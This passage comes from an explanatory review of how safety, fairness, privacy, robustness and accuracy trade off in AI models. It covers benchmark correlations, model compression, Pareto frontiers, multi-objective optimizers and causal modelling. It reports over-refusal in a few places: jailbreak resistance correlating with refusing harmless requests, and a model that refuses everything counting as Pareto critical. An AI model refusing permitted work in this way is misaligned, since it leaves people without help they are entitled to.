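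Some safety metrics partly measure general ability. The Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, adds a penalty for poor calibration (confidence that doesn't match how often the model is right) to a penalty for inaccuracy. In a simple case, a model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence scores 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but always reports 80% confidence scores 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10, a better score despite worse calibration. Across chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for the Brier score and 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

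A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with general ability. The 26 models ranged from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion, and size differences that large will explain most of the variation in scores on almost any test that takes skill. Two equally able models could still differ in how well they recognize moral norms. Some safety properties may also actually improve with ability. Ren and colleagues accept this, and argue that safety researchers should then work on problems that increasing model size alone won't solve.

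Negative correlations also need careful interpretation. More capable models know more biology, including the dangerous parts, so they score as less safe on WMDP. This correlation across models doesn't show whether removing the dangerous knowledge would make a model worse at anything else. Testing that requires comparing one model before and after the removal.

The figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking them as training methods change. Ulurmak and Kurban, who reviewed 373 studies published up to 2026, think it is still poorly understood how capability scores relate to robust safety. They recommend reporting the two separately instead of combining them in one safety score.

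## Several properties at once: joint scoreboards and joint optimization

Most studies of these tradeoffs compare two properties, but a hospital or a bank needs a model that is accurate, fair, private and robust at the same time. Some researchers score many finished models on every property and calculate how the scores correlate. Others modify one model and measure how every property changes.

### Correlations across finished models

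Correlations across finished models are hard to interpret because the models differ in size, developer and general ability. Suppose three small models score (45, 55), (50, 50) and (55, 45) on safety and helpfulness, and three large ones score (75, 85), (80, 80) and (85, 75). Among models of the same size, each extra point of safety comes with one less point of helpfulness. Across all six models, however, the correlation is +0.86 because the large models score higher on both.

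Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, ran 46 tests on 121 language models and grouped the results into nine scores. Some of the correlations were:

| Pair of scores | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding false statements; writing secure code | 0.73 | 0.62 to 0.81 |
| Answering harmless requests; resisting jailbreaks | −0.39 | −0.54 to −0.20 |
| Answering harmless requests; safety on plain harmful content | −0.22 | −0.40 to −0.02 |
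| Privacy; safety on plain harmful content | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.54 |

They conclude that models get worse at answering harmless requests as they get better at refusing harmful ones. A comparison between models can't establish how any one model changes. The correlation of −0.39 is also weak, accounting for only 15% of the variation.

The correlation also depends on which models are included. For the 20 models with the highest overall scores, the published figures give a correlation of −0.66 between answering harmless requests and resisting jailbreaks. Selecting the top 20 may itself have strengthened the correlation, because a model that does badly on both is unlikely to be included. Five of the 20 are also versions of Qwen 3.5 with almost identical results on these two scores.

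Privacy scores had little relation to most of the other scores, with an average absolute correlation of 0.13. Privacy scores often fell from one generation of a model family to the next. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the overall score rose by 3.8 points while the privacy score fell by 21.7. OpenAI changed many things between those models, so the drop doesn't show that greater capability reduces privacy. Grok improved on both scores from version 3 to version 4, and Deniz and colleagues accept that the privacy loss is not inherent.

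### Changing one model and measuring everything

Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, avoided differences between developers by compressing the same model in several ways. *Low-rank factorization* replaces a large weight matrix with a product of two thin ones, like the product that LoRA adds, and keeps only the matrix's strongest patterns. The researchers compressed the 13-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with three such methods and compared each result with the original:

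| Property | Test | Effect of compression |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data privacy | Reproducing email addresses from a known collection | Less leakage with every method |
| Privacy in conversation | Repeating personal details given earlier in the chat | More leakage, except when the prompt contained examples of leaking |
| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy lost when an attacker alters the text | Usually a smaller loss |
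| Ethics | Judging whether everyday actions are wrong | Worse, by up to 40% without examples in the prompt |
| Fairness | Gaps between groups in income predictions | Little change with one method, wider with the other two |

The two kinds of privacy moved in opposite directions. The privacy score in aiXamine averages four tests that include both kinds, so it could stay flat even if both changed a lot. Combining them may partly explain the score's weak correlations with other scores.

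Comparing versions of one model doesn't remove the influence of general ability. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% under attack, and a compressed version's falls from 70% to 50%. The compressed version loses fewer points, so it counts as more robust on this measure, but it is less accurate both with and without the attack. Similarly, a model that has forgotten much of its training data will reproduce fewer of the email addresses in it. Some of the apparent gains in robustness and privacy from compression may therefore come from a loss of general ability.

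The same problem affects the most dramatic result in aiXamine. Deniz and colleagues compared two base models with versions that other developers *distilled*, meaning trained on the output of a stronger model. In one case, distillation from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 cut the adversarial robustness score from 56.9 to 2.6. A different distillation method lowered robustness only moderately on one base model and raised it on the other. The team blames the large drop on a missing correction step in the R1 distillation, which they say makes the model overconfident and brittle.

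But the robustness tests are classification tasks with two or three possible answers, so guessing would score between 33% and 50%. A score of 2.6 suggests that the distilled model often gave no usable answer. The tests cut responses off at 2,048 tokens, and reasoning models often write more than that before they answer. The model's accuracy on unaltered text would show how much of the drop was caused by the attacks.

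Even a clean experiment of this kind measures the effect of only one change. If compression reduces leakage but worsens ethical judgment, another method may reduce leakage without worsening judgment. To find out whether the two properties conflict, researchers have to look for the best available combinations of them.

### Tracing a frontier

The most common method is to multiply each score by a weight, add the results, and pick the model with the highest total. Repeating this with different weights gives a series of models. Deniz and colleagues tried six sets of weights for uses such as health care and programming, and found that switching from one set to another reversed 27% of the pairwise rankings among the top 15 models. GPT-4o moved by up to 13 places.

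A weighted sum can't find every good compromise, however. Suppose three models have these scores for accuracy and safety:

- Model A: (0.90, 0.60)
- Model B: (0.80, 0.70)
- Model C: (0.75, 0.90)

None of A, B and C dominates another. Let w be the weight on accuracy and 1 − w the weight on safety. The weighted totals are 0.6 + 0.3w for A, 0.7 + 0.1w for B and 0.9 − 0.15w for C. B beats A only if w is below 0.5, and beats C only if w is above 0.8, so no weight selects B, and a researcher who used only weighted sums would miss it. As w rises past two thirds, the choice switches from C to A.

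A developer can find B by using a constraint, asking for the most accurate model with a safety score of at least 0.65. Varying the required safety level traces the whole frontier. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) defines the fairness frontier this way, by maximizing accuracy for each permitted gap in approval rates. The exact solution to that problem is a separate cutoff for each group, but for most combinations of properties, each new limit requires another training run.

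Randomizing can make B unnecessary. If a developer sends each case to A or C with equal probability, the expected scores are (0.825, 0.75), which beat B on both properties. Any probability of using A between one third and two thirds at least matches B. More generally, whenever no positive weights can select a model, some mixture of other models matches or beats it, as long as a mixture's scores are averages of its models' scores.

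Not every property averages in this way. An attacker who can repeat a harmful request ten times has a 99.9% chance of reaching the less safe model at least once. Choosing at random between a training method with ε = 1 and one with ε = 8 generally gives a guarantee close to ε = 8, because differential privacy bounds the worst case. People may also object to a lottery over loans or medical treatment. In these cases B is a useful option, and optimizing a weighted sum will not find it.

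Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, took published results for 21 language models on six properties and for eight models on eight properties. Eleven of the 21 models and seven of the eight were undominated, meaning no other model dominated them. Steinle then drew up to 100 million random sets of weights for the properties and recorded which model won under each. Only five of the 11 undominated models and four of the seven ever won.

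Steinle expects the missing models to appear as the number of samples grows. A few might, but the published scores rule this out for Vicuna-7B. The average of Llama 2's and GPT-3.5's scores is higher than Vicuna's score on all eight properties, including avoiding toxic text (63.5 against 28) and privacy (83.8 against 73). For any set of weights, at least one of those two models therefore has a higher total than Vicuna. Steinle recommends using the winners as a stricter standard than the frontier. This is reasonable for a buyer who ranks models by a weighted sum of their scores, but a buyer who requires a minimum score on each property could prefer a model that never wins.

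### Scoring a whole frontier

To compare two training methods, researchers often reduce each method's frontier to one number. *Hypervolume* is the area (or volume, with more than two properties) of all the score combinations that at least one of the method's models matches or beats, measured from a poor reference point. With the reference at (0, 0), the three models above have a hypervolume of

0.75 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.77.

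Adding a much worse model, with scores of (0.60, 0.50), leaves this number unchanged because the other models already cover its area. A method that produces three good models and seven bad ones therefore gets the same score as one that produces only the three good ones.

Sakata and Fukuchi add an *inverted hypervolume*, which measures the area between the models and an ideal point, so smaller is better. With the ideal at (1, 1), it is 0.075 for the three models and jumps to 0.20 when the bad model joins them. It has the opposite weakness. Keeping only C would lower it to 0.025, although the developer would have fewer options. They therefore report both numbers, as in this test on face photos:

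| Method | Hypervolume (higher is better) | Inverted hypervolume (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| FairBiNN | 0.888 | 0.258 |
| Sakata and Fukuchi's method | 0.858 | 0.101 |
| EPO | 0.846 | 0.444 |
| Group cutoffs on an ordinary model | 0.820 | 0.156 |
| One network with an adjustable fairness weight | 0.748 | 0.156 |

FairBiNN has the best hypervolume but a poor inverted hypervolume, because some of its settings give bad models. A team that can test every model before release will discard the bad ones, but a team that sets a fairness level once and trusts the result may end up with one.

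Both numbers change with the reference point, although Sakata and Fukuchi found that the ranking of methods mostly stayed the same. Both also have sampling error, as do the fairness curves for which Taufiq and colleagues computed intervals. A higher hypervolume shows that one method beat another, but not how far either is from the true frontier.

### Specialized optimizers and the plain weighted sum

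Training on a weighted sum can also make one property worse when both could improve. Suppose a model has two parameters. The direction (4, 1) improves helpfulness fastest, and the direction (−1, 1) improves harmlessness fastest. A step's approximate effect on each property is the dot product of the step and that property's direction. With equal weights, the step is the average of the two directions, (1.5, 1). It improves helpfulness by about 1.5 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 7 but changes harmlessness by about 1.5 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −0.5, even though other steps, such as (0, 1), improve both.

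*Gradient-based multi-objective methods* look for such steps. MGDA, one of the best known, takes the shortest step that is a weighted average of the two directions. CAGrad stays within a set distance of the ordinary averaged step and, within that range, does as much as possible for the property that gains least. In this example, with the distance set to half the length of the averaged step, they would do the following:

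| Method | Step | Effect on helpfulness | Effect on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (1.5, 1) | +7 | −0.5 |
| MGDA | (0, 1) | +1 | +1 |
| CAGrad | (0.86, 1.64) | +5.1 | +0.8 |

*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) tested these specialized methods in large language and vision experiments where one network has to learn several tasks. The methods gave no improvement over what ordinary optimization of a weighted average could achieve, although many papers have reported that they do better. Xin and colleagues also identify common training mistakes that can produce poor results.

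Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, 2022) went further and added up the task losses with equal weights. Combined with standard regularization and stabilization techniques, the plain sum matched or beat the complex methods in both supervised and reinforcement learning. Most of the complex methods also need a separate gradient for every task, which takes more memory and time. Kurin and colleagues suggest that many of these methods work partly as regularization, so comparing them with an unregularized baseline overstates their advantage.

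In the example above, a weighted sum with 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on harmlessness takes the same step as MGDA, which hints at why tuned weights are hard to beat. MGDA chooses new weights at every step, but this may add little once someone has found good fixed weights. These results are consistent with the example of models A, B and C. Weighted sums can miss parts of a frontier in principle, but the specialized methods available in 2022 did not gain from this in the experiments. Both studies used ordinary tasks, so they are indirect evidence about fairness, privacy or safety.

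### Conflicting objectives in language models

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, adapted CAGrad to language models. They trained on pairs of responses, with a label for each objective showing which response was better. In a dataset of about 93,000 pairs of summaries, the better summary was also the longer one in 60% of cases, so quality and brevity often conflicted. CAGrad tended to overcorrect toward the objective that the user cared about less. The new version, RACO, therefore caps each objective's weight in the correction at the weight the user chose.

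On the summaries, RACO's frontier lay outside those of a weighted sum and another recent method for two different models. In safety training, it usually balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better. An automatic judge that prioritized harmlessness preferred RACO's answers to a rival method's in 79% of comparisons in one setting, but only 43% in another. The published win rates are all multiples of 1/166, which suggests that each rests on about 83 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. Chen and colleagues also tuned RACO's correction distance for each group of models. Given the results of Xin and Kurin, a convincing comparison would tune the weighted sum equally.

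They prove that RACO approaches points where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero, which is also where ordinary training on the weighted sum tends to stop. Their theory therefore doesn't guarantee a better result than a weighted sum either. Any advantage has to come from reaching a better point of this kind.

All such points are *Pareto critical*, which means that no small change to the parameters would improve every objective at once to a first approximation. Equivalently, some weighted average of the gradients is zero:

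Σ λᵢ∇fᵢ(θ) = 0, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1.

Here fᵢ is the loss for objective i and θ are the parameters. Every smooth optimum satisfies this condition, but so do many poor models. Suppose a model refuses everything and therefore has the lowest possible harmlessness loss. The gradient of that loss is zero, so the model is Pareto critical, even if another model is just as harmless and far more helpful. The condition covers only small changes, and reaching the better model may take a large one. It also applies only to one network, one dataset and losses that approximate the properties of interest. A training run that stops at a Pareto-critical point is therefore no evidence of a true limit.

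Other researchers have asked how training one value affects a model's other values. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) used 29,568 descriptions of actions in social situations, each supporting or violating a value such as security, tradition or pleasure. Four language models rated the actions before and after an intervention meant to strengthen or weaken one value. For each pair of the ten broad values, the researchers calculated the rank correlation R between the shifts across situations. Their overall tax is

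nVAT = √(Σ R² / number of values).

The tax measures how much values move together, whether the movement is good or bad. It would rise if strengthening security also made a model more considerate in the same situations. But if strengthening security lowered the model's support for tradition by the same amount in every situation, the tax would stay the same, because a constant shift doesn't correlate with anything. A separate measure, the average shift in another value divided by the gain in the target value, detects that loss and is closer to what most people mean by a tradeoff.

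The reported taxes for prompt interventions ranged from 0.09 to 0.15. Chen and Shen must have left out each value's correlation with itself, which is 1 and would push the tax above 1. With ten values, a tax of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of only about 0.04. The tax also barely depended on how well the intervention worked. With eight examples in the prompt, an attempt to weaken the pursuit of pleasure had a gain of 0.83 on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.06 on GPT-4o mini, but the tax was 0.13 for both. Much of the tax may therefore be background variation unrelated to the intervention.

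They also compared two ways of training Qwen3-4B to place less value on power. They write that training on example answers produced the higher gain, but their table shows the reverse. Training on pairs of better and worse answers gained up to 0.125, with a tax of 0.131, while training on example answers gained at most 0.029, with a tax of 0.112. These results show that interventions differ in their side effects, but not that strengthening one value must weaken another.

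### Conflicts as incompatible demands for stability

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a single explanation for many of these conflicts. They treat each property as a requirement that a model's behavior stay the same, or *invariant*, under some change. Fairness requires stability when a person's group changes, privacy when one record enters or leaves the training data, and robustness when the setting changes. A model gains accuracy on the original data by using every correlation, including those that these requirements rule out. They argue that tradeoffs are unavoidable when the requirements are incompatible.

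The three demands are rarely incompatible in the strict sense, since a model that gives everyone the same fixed answer satisfies them all. They conflict when the model also has to be useful. The argument still helps developers focus on *which* information a model must ignore. If the unfair and useful information reach the prediction by different routes, a developer may be able to block only the unfair route.

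A *causal graph* is a diagram of these routes. Binkyte and colleagues illustrate its use with 6,000 simulated patients, where the task is to predict who will return to the hospital within 30 days. Apart from a constant, a patient's risk depends on

1.5 × lab result + 1.5 × insurance type + 0.2 × age group + hospital policy + random noise.

Age also affects lab results and insurance type. The researchers treat the effect of age through lab results as legitimate, but its direct effect and its effect through insurance as unfair. Each hospital's images also contain a distinctive artifact that doesn't affect a patient's risk.

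The paper compared five approaches. Adding noise to every feature for privacy lowered accuracy, and an attacker could still infer insurance type from the lab results. A demographic parity penalty reduced the influence of insurance but also weakened the useful signal from the lab results. A model that used the causal graph kept only the lab result and the hospital, and scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. Another model, trained on data from several simulated hospitals with varied insurance types, did best on a hospital held back for testing.

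Most of the causal model's lead follows from the setup. The fairness score measures how much predictions change with insurance type, which the causal model does not use. The explainability score measures reliance on the features the researchers called legitimate, so the causal model's score is perfect by definition. Fairness and privacy both depend on insurance type, so removing that feature improves both.

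The causal model's lead in accuracy is more surprising, because that model leaves out two real causes of readmission. It probably leads because it was the only one given the hospital as a feature, while the others had to be trained to infer the hospital from the image artifact. Binkyte and colleagues list this among their limitations, but argue that developers would know from the graph to include the hospital. An ordinary model with the hospital, lab result, age and insurance type should predict at least as well given enough data. Removing insurance type from that model would lower its accuracy, because insurance type affects risk as strongly as the lab result does, and the conflict between fairness and accuracy would reappear.

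The causal model also meets a different fairness standard from demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups. Older and younger patients have different lab results on average, so their predicted risks still differ. The base-rate bound still applies to any model that must satisfy demographic parity. Binkyte and colleagues accept that causal reasoning can't settle disagreements about which differences are fair, and that stronger privacy often makes a model less useful.

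Their causal model used the correct graph, which real developers have to infer from incomplete evidence. If the image artifact came from a portable scanner that hospitals used for patients too ill to move, a developer who treated it as irrelevant would discard a real sign of severe illness.
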